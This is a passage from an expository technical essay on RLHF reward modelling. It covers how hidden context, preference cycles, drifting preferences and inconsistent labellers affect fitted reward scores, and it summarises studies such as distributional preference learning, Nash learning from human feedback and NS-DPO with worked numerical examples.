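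By symmetry, the best fit gives all three replies the same score, so it predicts a 50 percent chance for each reply in every pair. Its average loss is 0.69 per label. A model that could set each pair's probability separately would predict a two-thirds chance for the reply she prefers more often, which lowers the loss to 0.64. A model given her location could bring the loss almost to zero.

Kaufmann and colleagues note that most theoretical work on RLHF assumes there are no cycles, which often simplifies the derivations. The reader in this example has an ordinary ranking in each place, so she isn't irrational. Her cycle disappears if the reward model receives her location as an input, so the example is an objection to leaving out context rather than to using one number.

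### Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) work out what the fit does with any set of replies and any hidden context, which they take to include a labeller's instructions and the date of her answer.

If a developer draws pairs of replies uniformly at random and collects unlimited labels, the fitted reward scores provably rank the replies by Borda count, which is the average chance that a labeller prefers a reply to the others in the set. The name comes from a voting rule in which each ballot gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below them.

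The proof uses the same step as the averaging argument. At the minimum of the loss, the slope with respect to each reply's score is zero. Without regularisation, this means that for every reply $a$,

$$\sum_{c \neq a} \sigma\left(r_a - r_c\right) = \sum_{c \neq a} p(a,c),$$

where $p(a,c)$ is the pooled share of labels that prefer $a$ to $c$. The reply's predicted wins must add up to its actual wins. Since the left side rises with $r_a$, a reply with more wins gets a higher score. Who preferred it, and in which state, makes no difference beyond the total.

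In a numerical example from their proofs, a bold reply is worth 10 in 60 percent of contexts and nothing in the rest. A safe reply is worth 3 in 90 percent of contexts, including all of those where the bold one succeeds, and 1 in the others. A plain reply is always worth 2. The bold reply has the highest average value, at 6 against 2.8 and 2, and it beats each of the others in 60 percent of comparisons. But the safe reply beats the plain one 90 percent of the time, so its Borda count is higher than the bold reply's (0.60 against 0.57). The fit scores the safe reply about 0.15 points above the bold one. It predicts that labellers will choose the bold reply over the safe one 46 percent of the time, but they choose it 60 percent of the time.

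If the developer removed the plain reply from the data, the bold reply would score 0.41 points above the safe one. The ranking of two replies can therefore depend on what else is in the dataset. When developers collect labels in rounds, the scores could change between rounds even if no labeller changed her mind, because each new version of the language model writes a different mix of replies.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that some hidden context is harmless. If it adds independent random amounts to the replies' values, all drawn from the same distribution, the fitted ranking matches the ranking by average value under a mild condition. The bold reply doesn't meet the same-distribution requirement because its value varies far more than those of the other replies.

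No method that learns only from comparisons, including the one that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, can always recover a reply's average value. Suppose one reply is always worth 0 and another is worth 3 or −1 with equal probability, for an average of 1. Labellers would split evenly between them. They would also split evenly if the second reply were worth 1 or −3 with equal probability, for an average of −1, so even unlimited labels would look identical in the two cases.

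### A distribution over scores

Their method, distributional preference learning, gives each reply a range of possible scores. In one version, the network returns a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$. Assuming that the scores of the two replies vary independently, it predicts that a labeller will prefer $a$ to $b$ with probability

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2 + s_b^2}}\right),$$

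where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A second version spreads probability over ten evenly spaced scores. The spread stands for disagreement between contexts, so it needn't vanish as the data grow.

A developer can use the spread to find replies that divide labellers, or to rank replies more cautiously by a low percentile of their scores instead of the mean. If one reply has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, and another has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the first ranks higher by the mean. At the 1st percentile they score about −2.7 and −0.2, so the second ranks higher.

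Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons. Labellers had judged half of the pairs by which reply was more helpful and the other half by which was less harmful. A reward model trained on both halves doesn't receive the criterion used for each pair, so the criterion is hidden context. The test used 187 jailbreak prompts, designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer, and paired each with one safe reply and one harmful reply. The researchers measured how often each reward model scored the harmful reply higher, and how often its scores matched people's judgements of helpfulness on ordinary prompts.

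| Reward model | Training labels | Prefers the harmful reply | Agrees on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and deviation | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Same, ranked by 1st percentile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten score levels | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Same, ranked by 1st percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

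Pooling produced a compromise here too. The standard model trained on both sets of labels preferred the harmful reply in about 47 of the 187 cases, and the best distributional model did so in about 25. The improvement came from cautiously ranking replies by a low percentile of their scores, because both distributional models did worse than the standard one when they ranked replies by mean score. Caution is appropriate for harmful requests, but the same rule would also penalize a list that fresh readers love and tired readers dislike.

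The method can also estimate the share of variation in scores that the text of the replies explains. In the version with means and deviations, this share was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for the pooled labels. In the version with ten score levels, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The pooled labels had the lowest share in both versions, but no fixed threshold would reveal hidden context, because the pooled labels in the first version and the harmlessness labels in the second both had a share of 0.53.

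The researchers had to create part of the conflict. In the original data, most of the helpfulness prompts were ordinary requests and most of the harmlessness prompts were attempts to provoke bad behaviour, so reward models could use the prompt to determine which standard applied. To hide the objective, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite objective. When GPT-3.5 used the same objective as the human labellers, it agreed with them 63 percent of the time. The experiment shows that a single score averages over the objectives when the input doesn't reveal which one applies. But the original data support the defenders of a single score, since an ordinary reward model worked when its input revealed the context.

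### A list of scores

Vamplew and colleagues propose a reward that gives a separate score for each objective. For example, a list might score 3 for detail and 1 for ease of reading, while a sentence might score 1 for detail and 3 for ease. A utility function then combines the scores. If tiredness changes only how much a reader cares about ease, a developer can update the function's weights and keep the scores.

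One of the main arguments for this view is that a weighted sum can't express every trade-off. Suppose three replies score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two objectives. A reader who wants the lower of the two scores to be as high as possible prefers the third reply. With weights that add up to 1, the third reply always totals 4, while one of the others always totals at least 5, so no choice of weights selects it. Ranking the replies by their lower score does select it. That lower score is still a single number, so the example counts against adding up objectives with fixed weights more than against single scores in general.

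Their other argument concerns preferences that change. An agent that learns about each objective separately can prepare policies for many possible utility functions, then switch when people's priorities change. It would have no basis for switching if it had only ever received a single combined reward. They propose a cycle in which the system computes these policies, selects and follows one, and has an overseer review the results. If the overseer finds the trade-off was wrong, she can choose another policy without retraining the agent.

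Scoring objectives separately depends on someone naming the right objectives in advance and on labellers judging each one consistently. If a tired labeller misjudges how detailed a reply is, the separate scores drift too. Vamplew and colleagues argue from theory and biology, and report no experiment of their own on human labels.

### Comparing replies directly

A pairwise preference model takes a prompt and two replies and returns the chance that a person prefers the first. It doesn't need to score each reply separately, so it can predict a two-thirds chance for every step of the cycle. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, its predictions also don't depend on which pairs the developer sampled, unlike Bradley-Terry scores.

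The language model still needs a target. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, set up a game in which two policies write replies and each tries to be preferred. They look for the policy

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi'),$$

which does as well as possible against its strongest rival. When both players use it, neither can gain by changing, which is what game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. In the cycle, the solution is to write A, B and C a third of the time each. Against a rival that always writes A, this mixture ties when it also writes A, wins a third of the time with B and wins two thirds of the time with C, which averages one half. The same holds against B and C.

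Munos and colleagues argue that a Nash mixture of replies represents a varied population better than a reward model does. In their example, the preferences of three types of people form a cycle, in which two-thirds of people prefer each reply to the next. If one type becomes slightly rarer, one reply gets the highest reward, and a policy that only maximises reward always gives that reply. If that type becomes slightly more common, the policy always gives a different reply, while the Nash mixture changes only a little.

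This comparison leaves out the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Suppose the rarer type makes up 31.3 percent of people and the others 34.3 percent each. The fitted scores then differ by at most 0.04. With a $\beta$ of 0.1 and a starting model that writes each reply equally often, standard RLHF would produce a model that writes the three replies about 40, 33 and 27 percent of the time. The Nash solution, without a penalty, gives 34, 34 and 31 percent. The difference is real but much smaller than a switch from one reply to another.

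Swamy and colleagues found a simple way to compute the same kind of solution. The current policy produces several attempts, the preference model compares them, and each attempt's reward is its win rate against the others. They prove that one policy playing against itself is enough to find this solution, because a win for one side is always an equal loss for the other.

The experiments used small decision problems and simulated robots, leaving language models to later work. When the combined preferences of three simulated populations formed a cycle, the method found almost exactly the right mixture of options, while a policy trained on a reward model usually settled on a single option. With some labels flipped at random, the method matched the reward model on some tasks and did clearly worse on others, because it had no fitted model to average out the noise.

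In another of their tests, a simulated robot had to earn as much as possible while staying under a limit in the last quarter of each run. The reward-model approach often did poorly. But that reward model scored each moment without its history, whereas the preference function compared whole runs. The missing history may therefore explain the result as much as the use of a single number does.

Munos and colleagues trained language models to summarise texts, with Google's PaLM 2 Large as the judge. Their best version beat an RLHF baseline in 60 percent of comparisons, and a version trained purely by self-play won 49 percent. They don't claim their approach is superior, because the two pipelines used different learned models and a fair comparison would need more work.

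Pairwise models don't solve the problem of the tired labeller. If she gives half her labels when fresh and half when tired, an ideal pairwise model predicts a 55 percent chance that she prefers A to B, and the Nash policy always produces A. If she gives 30 percent of her labels when fresh, the policy always produces B. The labelling schedule can therefore reverse the policy, just as it reversed the reward model's ranking.

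The Nash mixture also helps less when the cycle comes from one person in several contexts. If she reads equally often at her desk, on the train and at night, she gets her first, second and third choices a third of the time each, whether the policy always writes A or mixes at random. A policy that received her context could give her the first choice every time.

### Choosing one answer

Defenders of the single score reply that an assistant has to send one answer, however much information the developer has stored. All of these replacements reduce their richer information before the assistant answers. The cautious version of distributional preference learning ranks replies by one percentile. Vamplew's group uses a utility function to select a policy, and Swamy's group trains on a win rate, which is a single number for each attempt. The win rate changes as the policy changes during training,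 so it is not a fixed score.

A Nash mixture is a partial exception, since it specifies how often to write each reply without ranking any above the others. Equal scores can't specify those proportions. If all three replies in the cycle have the same score, the penalty keeps the policy at the starting model's proportions, so a model that wrote A 80 percent of the time would continue to do so.

The stronger answer to the defenders is that it matters when judgments are reduced to a single score. Vamplew and colleagues allow that the brain may convert different rewards into something like a common currency, but add that the exchange rate depends on context, so that food is worth more to a hungry animal. An assistant could likewise keep judgments from different contexts separate until it knows which context it is in, and only then settle on one ranking.

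This is possible only if the data record the context of each label. Suppose a developer has recorded when each labeller last took a break, and finds that fresh labellers prefer A 90 percent of the time and tired ones 20 percent. She can then train only on the labels from fresh labellers, or estimate both sets of preferences. If she has only the pooled figure of 55 percent, she can't tell whether the two rates were 90 and 20 percent, 60 and 50 percent, or 55 percent for both groups.

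## The view that a fixed score works if it is kept current

One practical answer to the critics is to treat a reward model as a snapshot of what people preferred when they labelled. When the snapshot goes out of date, the developer collects new labels and fits a new model. This requires only the date of each label, which developers usually know, even though they may not know how tired the labeller was. At any moment, the score is still one number that depends only on the prompt and the reply.

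Updating the reward score is meant to handle long-term drift in preferences. Whether it works depends on how fast preferences change compared with how often the developer refits the score, and on how they handle the old labels.

### Training in rounds

RLHF has worked in rounds since 2017, when Paul Christiano and colleagues published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which later work on language models built on. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) group it with methods in which people compare batches of an agent's behaviour and the developer periodically updates the policy. They add that training can become unstable when the policy and the reward model change together. Llama 2's fourteen rounds followed a similar pattern, though not mainly to keep up with changing preferences.

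Suppose readers slowly tire of lists. At first, the true score of a page of lists is 0.8 points higher than that of a single sentence, and this gap falls by 0.1 points a month. A developer fits a reward model to labels collected over six weeks. The fit reflects preferences at the middle of that period, so it is about three weeks old when labelling ends, and the error is still below 0.1 points. A year later, the model still scores the lists about 0.7 points higher, while readers prefer the sentence by about 0.5. If the developer refits every three months, the error never exceeds about 0.4 points, although the model may keep scoring lists higher for nearly four months after readers have come to prefer the sentence.

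When preferences drift slowly, a fixed score that is refitted regularly is a reasonable approximation. But every refit costs money for labels, and the language model has to be retrained before users notice any difference. The developer must also decide whether to keep the earlier labels, which pull the new fit towards old tastes, or discard them and have less data about every preference.

### Discounting old labels

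*Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) proposes a compromise called Non-Stationary Direct Preference Optimisation (NS-DPO), which keeps every label but gives older ones less weight.

The method modifies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the separate reward model. DPO starts from the policy $\pi$ that best solves the standard RLHF objective. For that policy, the reward and the probabilities satisfy

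$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x),$$

where $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt. It cancels when two replies to the same prompt are compared, so a reply's score amounts to how much more likely the trained model makes it than the starting model did. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, a reply that training has made ten times as likely scores 0.23 points more than one whose probability hasn't changed. The developer then puts these scores into the Bradley-Terry loss.

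DPO, like ordinary RLHF, assumes that the reward doesn't change over time. Son and colleagues replace the Bradley-Terry model with a dynamic version, in which the reward also depends on the time step $t$ of the label:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x, t) = \sigma\left(r(x,y,t) - r(x,y',t)\right).$$

This is the function with time as an input that defenders of a single score propose. But Son and colleagues don't try to learn it for every $t$. They estimate only the reward at the present step $T$, by minimising

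$$L = -\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1} \ln \sigma(h_i),$$

where $h_i$ is the chosen reply's score minus the rejected one's, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. (This $\gamma$ discounts past labels, whereas the discount factor of reinforcement learning applies to future rewards.) The newest labels, from step $T-1$, have a weight of 1. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a label loses half its weight in about 13.5 steps and 99 percent of it in 90. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the method turns back into DPO.

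Suppose readers choose lists over the sentence 80 percent of the time for 80 steps and then 30 percent of the time for the next 20, with the same number of labels at every step. As with fresh and tired labellers, the loss is smallest when the predicted chance of choosing lists equals the weighted share of labels for lists. The last column of the table shows how many steps of equally weighted labels would give an average as precise as the weighted one.

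| Weighting | Share for lists | Fitted gap, lists minus sentence | Equivalent steps of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labels equal | 0.70 | 0.85 | 100 |
| $\gamma = 0.95$ | 0.48 | −0.09 | 39 |
| $\gamma = 0.9$ | 0.36 | −0.57 | 19 |
| Last 20 steps only | 0.30 | −0.85 | 20 |

The true gap at the end is −0.85. Equal weights give a gap of the right size but with the wrong sign. A $\gamma$ of 0.95 gives the right sign, but the gap is so small that readers would seem barely to care. Dropping everything from before the switch works best in this example, but a developer can only do that if she knows when the switch happened.

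### What drift costs in data

Son and colleagues don't assume any particular pattern of drift. They write the preferences at each step as a list of $d$ parameters, $\theta^*_t$, and limit only the total distance that these parameters travel:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \left\lVert \theta^*_{t+1} - \theta^*_t \right\rVert_2 \le B_T.$$

A single jump of length 3 uses up as much of this budget as a hundred small steps of 0.03.

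The error in the fit then has two parts. One comes from having a limited number of noisy labels, and the other from labels that describe earlier preferences. Lowering $\gamma$ reduces the second but increases the first, because fewer labels count. To balance them, Son and colleagues set

$$\gamma = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{B_T}{dT}}.$$

The proof bounds how far the trained policy's expected reward can fall below the best policy's. With $n$ labels, the gap is at most of order $d\,B_T^{1/2}\,n^{-1/4}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The usual bound without drift shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$, so halving the bound takes 16 times the data with drift, instead of 4 times. Both rates are upper limits, so the comparison doesn't prove that drift makes learning this much slower. The proof covers only log-linear policies, which are much simpler than a full language model, and requires some labels from every time step.

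The $n^{-1/4}$ rate applies when the total drift $B_T$ stays fixed while the data grow. If preferences keep moving at a steady pace, $B_T$ grows with $n$, and the error bound stops shrinking. A longer history doesn't help much, since most of it describes tastes that people no longer have. To reduce the error bound further, the developer has to collect more labels per month.

Setting $\gamma$ by the formula also requires knowing $B_T$, the total distance the parameters move. In a small artificial test by Son and colleagues, eight parameters move about 3.1 over 100 steps, which gives a $\gamma$ of about 0.94. Nobody knows $B_T$ for real readers before collecting the labels.

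### Tests with simulated drift

That artificial test had 16 possible actions and 20 comparisons per time step. Preferences stayed fixed for the first third of the steps, rotated to a new setting during the second third, and stayed fixed for the last third. Son and colleagues measured how often each method correctly predicted preferences at the next step. NS-DPO was right more than 80 percent of the time for any $\gamma$ from 0.5 to 0.97, and ordinary DPO did worst. A sliding window, which ignores labels older than a cutoff, was about as accurate as NS-DPO when it covered 33 steps, the length of the final stable period. Longer windows included conflicting labels and did worse.

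Many values of $\gamma$ worked, which is encouraging, but the problem has only eight parameters and so needs few labels. At a $\gamma$ of 0.5, the fit relies on roughly the last three steps, or 60 comparisons, which would be far too few for most of what a language model has to learn.

For their language tests, Son and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. Accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the model's implied scores rank the preferred reply higher, so guessing gives 50 percent.

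One test used survey questions about global issues and the distribution of answers in each country. The labels followed American answers for the first 33 of 100 steps, then shifted gradually to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil, which they followed for the last 33. The researchers kept only answers whose popularity differed by at least 20 percentage points between the two countries, and took 10,000 pairs for training. On new questions, NS-DPO scored above 60 percent for all three countries, against about 55 percent for the methods that ignored time.

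Son and colleagues also tried adding the time step to each prompt in ordinary DPO, which made no meaningful difference. This result counts against the proposal to treat time as another input, although it comes from one small model. The test also used step 101, which never appeared in training, so the model had to extrapolate, as it would with any calendar date.

In another test, preferences changed abruptly. Two existing reward models supplied the labels in place of people. PairRM labelled everything before a switch at step 51, 66 or 81, and ArmoRM labelled everything after it. The researchers varied the share of training pairs on which the two models disagreed from 50 to 100 percent. When the switch came late and the disagreement was large, NS-DPO was up to 20 points more accurate than the methods that ignored time. In those cases most of the training labels were out of date, and ordinary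 DPO learned the old preferences. NS-DPO and ordinary DPO performed about equally when the reward models disagreed on 70 percent of pairs or fewer, or when there was no drift.

In the last set of tests, the labels on 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's public dataset shifted from following a helpfulness score to following a safety score. When the shift was gradual, over the middle third of the period, NS-DPO beat DPO by more than 10 points. NS-DPO also did better when the switch was abrupt, but the researchers calculated $\gamma$ from the date of the switch, which a developer watching real preferences wouldn't know. For a switch at step 81, their formula gives a $\gamma$ of about 0.76, so every label from before the switch gets less than half a percent of full weight.

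These experiments show that discounting helps when preferences have recently shifted a lot, and that it does little harm when they haven't shifted. But Son and colleagues assigned all the dates and designed all the drift, so we can't learn from the results how often real labels shift that much.

### Comparing judgments made seconds apart

People's standards can also change within minutes, much too fast for retraining to keep up. Ji and Chen used recordings of 50 people who each watched a program learn three video games and continuously rated its behaviour between −1 and 1. An earlier system, GUIDE, trained a reward model to predict these ratings directly. Ji and Chen suspected that raters praised the program for wandering early on but later expected it to head for its goal. They found that nearly identical clips from different times could receive very different ratings.

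The solution is to compare only ratings made close together. Each window holds ten consecutive ratings, which cover five seconds of play and yield 45 pairs. If two ratings differ by less than 5 percent of the full range, the pair counts as a tie. The Bradley-Terry model then turns the pairs into a reward model for the person who gave the ratings.

Suppose a rater gradually becomes stricter, so that after ten minutes she scores everything half a point lower. Two ratings five seconds apart then differ by only about 0.004 points, far less than the 0.1 points that count as a tie, so the shift barely affects the comparisons. But the method can't remove a change in which behavior she prefers. If she prefers wandering in the early windows and a direct route in the later ones, both sets of pairs go into one reward model, which has no information about time and averages them.

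After the people had left, the programs trained for another 15 to 50 minutes on the learned rewards alone. For the 15 people who scored highest on cognitive tests, Ji and Chen's reward models beat GUIDE's in all three games. For all 50 people, they did slightly worse than GUIDE's in one game, Find Treasure. Performance dropped when Ji and Chen removed the five-second limit, so the limit seems to help.

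A second version had all 50 people's reward models vote on each pair and used the share of votes as the label. This version did best in the main comparison, and it also beat the expert-designed rewards in the two games that had them. Its advantage over the individual version comes from combining people's preferences, which reduces the effect of any one careless rater, and has little to do with changes over time. In both versions, nobody updates the final reward model afterwards.

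### Corrections from users

A developer can also keep preferences current without retraining a model, by storing them as written notes. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that keeps such notes on each user. It can ask a question before it acts, and the user can correct it afterwards. In the paper's example, the assistant learns that Kate's favourite drink is Coke. When it brings her Coke while she is sleepy, she explains that she prefers tea at those times. Later her taste changes and she asks for coffee instead.

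Asking questions before acting doesn't solve the problem, because an assistant with a clear but outdated note has no reason to ask. Suppose a user makes $T$ requests and changes her preferences at most $K$ times. Liang and colleagues prove that if the assistant gets no feedback after acting, the expected number of errors grows in proportion to $T$. If it updates its notes after the first error following each change, the number grows only in proportion to $K$. With these updates, a user with 1,000 requests and three preference changes might see about three errors instead of hundreds.

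The proof assumes that a correction reveals the right action and that preferences stay the same between changes. If a user's taste shifts slightly with every request, $K$ is about as large as $T$ and the guarantee is useless. The assistant must also interpret each correction correctly. If it takes "tea when I'm sleepy" as a general change of mind, it will wrongly bring tea when Kate is wide awake.

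Liang and colleagues tested four versions on household robot tasks and online shopping, with language models playing most of the users' part. The assistants learned each user's preferences and took a test. The users' preferences then changed, and the assistants learned again before a second test. The table gives the percentage of tasks they completed correctly in each test.

| Assistant | Household, before change | Household, after change | Shopping, before change | Shopping, after change |
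|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Asks before acting | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Accepts corrections afterwards | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| Both | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

In the household tasks, an assistant that could only ask questions beforehand did worse after the change than one with no memory, so its outdated notes hurt its performance. The same assistant improved in the shopping tasks, but its second-test score of 56.0 was still well below the scores of the versions that accepted corrections.

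Corrections are limited because users react only to what the system shows them. In *PREFER*, Roy, Capponi and Goyal (2026) studied a program that picks sentences from product reviews for a shopper and learns from her ratings which of ten topics she cares about. When a simulated shopper's interest moved gradually from one topic to another, the program's estimates lagged behind. A version that added some randomness to its choices recovered better than one that always picked the sentences it scored highest, probably because the latter kept showing the old topic and learned little about the new one. The paper's study with 61 people did not test changing interests.

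The same thing could happen when a developer refits a reward model. If the current language model answers almost everything in lists, labellers rarely see good plain answers, so the new labels provide little evidence that readers have come to prefer them.

### Forgetting only what has changed

A reader who used to want short answers and now wants detailed ones probably still wants them to be accurate. But discounting labels by age makes an old label about accuracy lose weight as fast as an old label about length. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) calls this mix of changing and stable preferences partial stationarity and proposes a method that forgets selectively.

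Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy's system is a small network that chooses which of several language models' replies to show a user. It represents each pairing of user and reply as 128 numbers and tracks how much evidence it has for each direction in that space. When the error in predicting a user's rating is larger than the recent average for that user, the system lowers its confidence only along the direction of that reply and tries more alternatives there. The researchers estimate that if about five of the 128 directions have changed, forgetting equally in all directions would add roughly 25 times as much total uncertainty to get the same effect in those five.

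PEARL was tested on PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated replies from 21 language models, with drift simulated by reversing some users' ratings. With half the users reversed, PEARL's average reward was 0.641 on a scale from 0 to 1. A system that kept learning but always chose the reply with the highest predicted reward averaged 0.601. The best sliding window averaged 0.560, only slightly more than the 0.542 from choosing at random. With no drift, the first two systems were nearly equal, at 0.681 for PEARL and 0.684 for the other.

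The sliding window's poor result is a reason to avoid discarding old data crudely, but it doesn't directly test the argument about partial drift. The researchers reversed every rating from each affected user, so someone who had valued accurate replies now rated them badly. The drift was partial only in that some users were unaffected. A closer test would change how long a user likes replies to be, but not her preference for accuracy.

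When the preferences of three quarters of the users were reversed in the experiment, a model that never updated earned 0.480, less than the 0.537 from random choice.

### Whether newer labels are better

Discounting labels by date assumes that the newest ones are the best evidence of what people want. But new labels can also differ from old ones because the developer hired another labelling company, rewrote the instructions or started to collect harder prompts. If the new instructions favour cautious replies, discounting will make the score reward caution as if the public had come to prefer it. Even when people's preferences have changed, they may not want the latest ones to take priority, and choosing a weighting formula doesn't resolve that question of values.

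The loss of old data matters most for rare subjects. Suppose one comparison per time step concerns drug interactions, and people's preferences on that subject haven't changed. After 100 steps, a $\gamma$ of 0.95 makes the 100 labels about as informative as 39, and the typical sampling error grows by about 60 percent. Developers could reduce this loss by discounting labels about style faster than labels about accuracy, but they would first have to decide how to classify each label, and many comparisons involve both.

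Discounting does the most damage when its time scale is too short. Suppose the labeller who prefers reply A to reply B 90 percent of the time when fresh and 20 percent when tired makes 40 comparisons and tires after the first 20. With equal weights, A wins 55 percent of the labels and scores 0.20 points more than B. If the developer counts each comparison as a time step and sets $\gamma$ to 0.95, the tired half of the session gets 74 percent of the weight. A's share falls to 38 percent, and it scores 0.47 points less than B. Discounting has given the most weight to the labels that are the worst guide to what she thinks after a rest.

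Fast discounting also treats a change of context as a change in preference. The reader who wants short replies on weekdays and long ones at weekends hasn't changed her mind on Saturday morning. But with daily time steps and a $\gamma$ of 0.5, labels favoring short replies carry 98 percent of the weight in a fit on Friday night and 24 percent in a fit on Sunday night, so each fit is wrong the next day.

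A developer can avoid both problems by using longer time steps, such as months, so that each step has about the same mix of labels from weekdays and weekends, and from when the labeller is fresh and tired. The weights then follow only long-term drift and don't separate the conditions mixed within each month. If the labeller keeps the same schedule, each monthly refit will give the same 55 percent for A.

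## Whether labellers have stable preferences to record

Refitting a score, discounting old labels and adding time as an input all assume that each label records a preference the labeller held when she gave it. If she had no preference between two replies and clicked one to reach the next screen, no later step can recover a preference from her click. Survey researchers and psychologists have studied answers like this since the 1960s. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply that work to preference data in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, and want developers to check whether labels are preferences before arguing about how to combine them.

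### Answers without opinions

The political scientist Philip Converse studied the answers that the same Americans gave to the same survey questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. In 1964 he reported that on several issues a person's answer in one interview hardly predicted their answer in the next. He concluded that many people had no opinion and answered anyway. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People may give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and adding a "don't know" option can dramatically change the distribution of answers.

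People may answer the same question differently in two interviews because they changed their minds or because they had no opinion and answered at random. Converse distinguished the two by comparing answers over different lengths of time. Suppose 20 percent of people hold a fixed opinion on a yes-or-no question and the rest toss a coin at each interview. Answers from any two interviews then match for 60 percent of people, whether the interviews are two years apart or four. Suppose instead that everyone has an opinion and a random 20 percent switch sides every two years. Answers then match for 80 percent of people after two years but only 68 percent after four. On a question about leaving electric power and housing to private business, Converse found that answers matched about as well over four years as over two, as they would if people were tossing coins.

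A developer could run the same check on labellers. If their second labels differ from their first as often after an hour as after three months, long-term drift probably doesn't explain the differences.

### Bets and prices

Some answers do express a preference, but one the person formed while answering. In a 1971 experiment, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered students pairs of bets with almost the same average value. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99 percent chance of winning \$4 and a 1 percent chance of losing \$1. The long shot gave a 33 percent chance of winning \$16 and a 67 percent chance of losing \$2. Each is worth about \$3.95 on average.

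The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. Later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. Of the 173 students, 127 put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. A student with a fixed value for each bet would have put the higher price on the bet they chose. Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people setting a price start from the amount they could win and adjust too little for the odds, whereas people choosing between bets pay more attention to the odds.

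People sometimes prefer one option when choosing between two but rate the other higher when scoring each alone. Psychologists call this a preference reversal, and it could happen with replies too. A labeller comparing two replies might pick a single sentence over a page of lists because it is quicker to read, but give the lists a higher score when rating each reply alone because they cover more. Some preference datasets contain choices and others contain scores, so two developers could train reward models with opposite rankings from the same person's labels. Even if the reward model took the type of question as an input, the developer would still have to decide which answer to train on.

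In 1995 Slovic gathered findings like these under the heading "the construction of preference". On this account, people build an answer from whatever considerations seem relevant when they are asked, rather than consulting a complete ranking they already hold. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's work on framing is the best-known example. People choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90 percent survival rate than when told that it has a 10 percent mortality rate. The political scientist John Zaller described opinions as samples from a mixed set of considerations. If three quarters of the considerations a labeller might think of favour the lists, and one comes to mind each time, she will pick the lists 75 percent of the time, and her answers will vary even though nothing about her has changed.

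### Weak preferences

The standard method handles that last case easily. The Bradley-Terry model is a random-utility model, in which each option has a fixed value for a person plus a random amount that varies from one choice to the next. It turns a 75 percent share into a score gap of 1.10, which represents a weak but real preference for the lists. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on such a preference can be defensible.

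On this view, we should expect some inconsistency. The labeller who picks the lists 69 percent of the time would match her own earlier choice only 57 percent of the time ($0.69^2 + 0.31^2$), even if her preference never changed. On a pair where she picks the better reply 90 percent of the time, her choices would match 82 percent of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues propose, as one diagnostic, the share of repeated items that get the same label, and they treat a share near 50 percent as a sign of non-attitudes. A steady but weak preference would also produce a share close to 50 percent.

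Labellers without a preference do the most harm when their choices lean one way, because random choices can't reverse a ranking. If they click the reply on the left, the developer can shuffle the sides, but if they click the longer one, the reward model learns that length is good. Ghafouri and colleagues say that a random-utility model does not distinguish a weak preference from a missing one, or from variation that depends on features the model ought to ignore, such as surface wording or presentation order.

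Repeated labels can separate some of these cases, but two or three per pair may not be enough. Suppose a labeller matches herself on 76 percent of repeated pairs. She might have a firm preference on 52 percent of pairs and choose at random on the rest, or she might favour one reply with 86 percent probability on every pair. A third label doesn't help, since all three would match on 64 percent of pairs in both cases. With four labels, her choices would split two against two on 18 percent of pairs in the first case and 9 percent in the second. To tell these cases apart, a developer would therefore need the same person to judge the same pair at least four times. Ghafouri and colleagues note that in the most widely used RLHF datasets people rarely judge the same output even twice.

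### Similar prompts in PRISM

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two datasets in which the same person had sometimes scored similar prompts. PRISM, which Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy also used, has scores of up to 100 for language models' replies. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful it would be to answer each prompt, from 0 to 100. The researchers used a small language model to convert each prompt into a list of numbers, and counted two prompts as similar if the cosine similarity of their lists was at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms. They then compared the scores that the same person gave to both. They counted a gap of 15 points or more as a conflict because that is about one standard deviation of the gaps within a person.

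Annotators gave conflicting scores on 136 of 683 similar pairs (20 percent) in PRISM and 240 of 673 (36 percent) in PluriHarms. Ghafouri and colleagues also calculated a rate for each person, and found that the median annotator gave conflicting scores on 56 percent of their own similar pairs in PRISM and 37 percent in PluriHarms. The researchers conclude that inconsistency is routine in labelling and not caused by a few careless workers.

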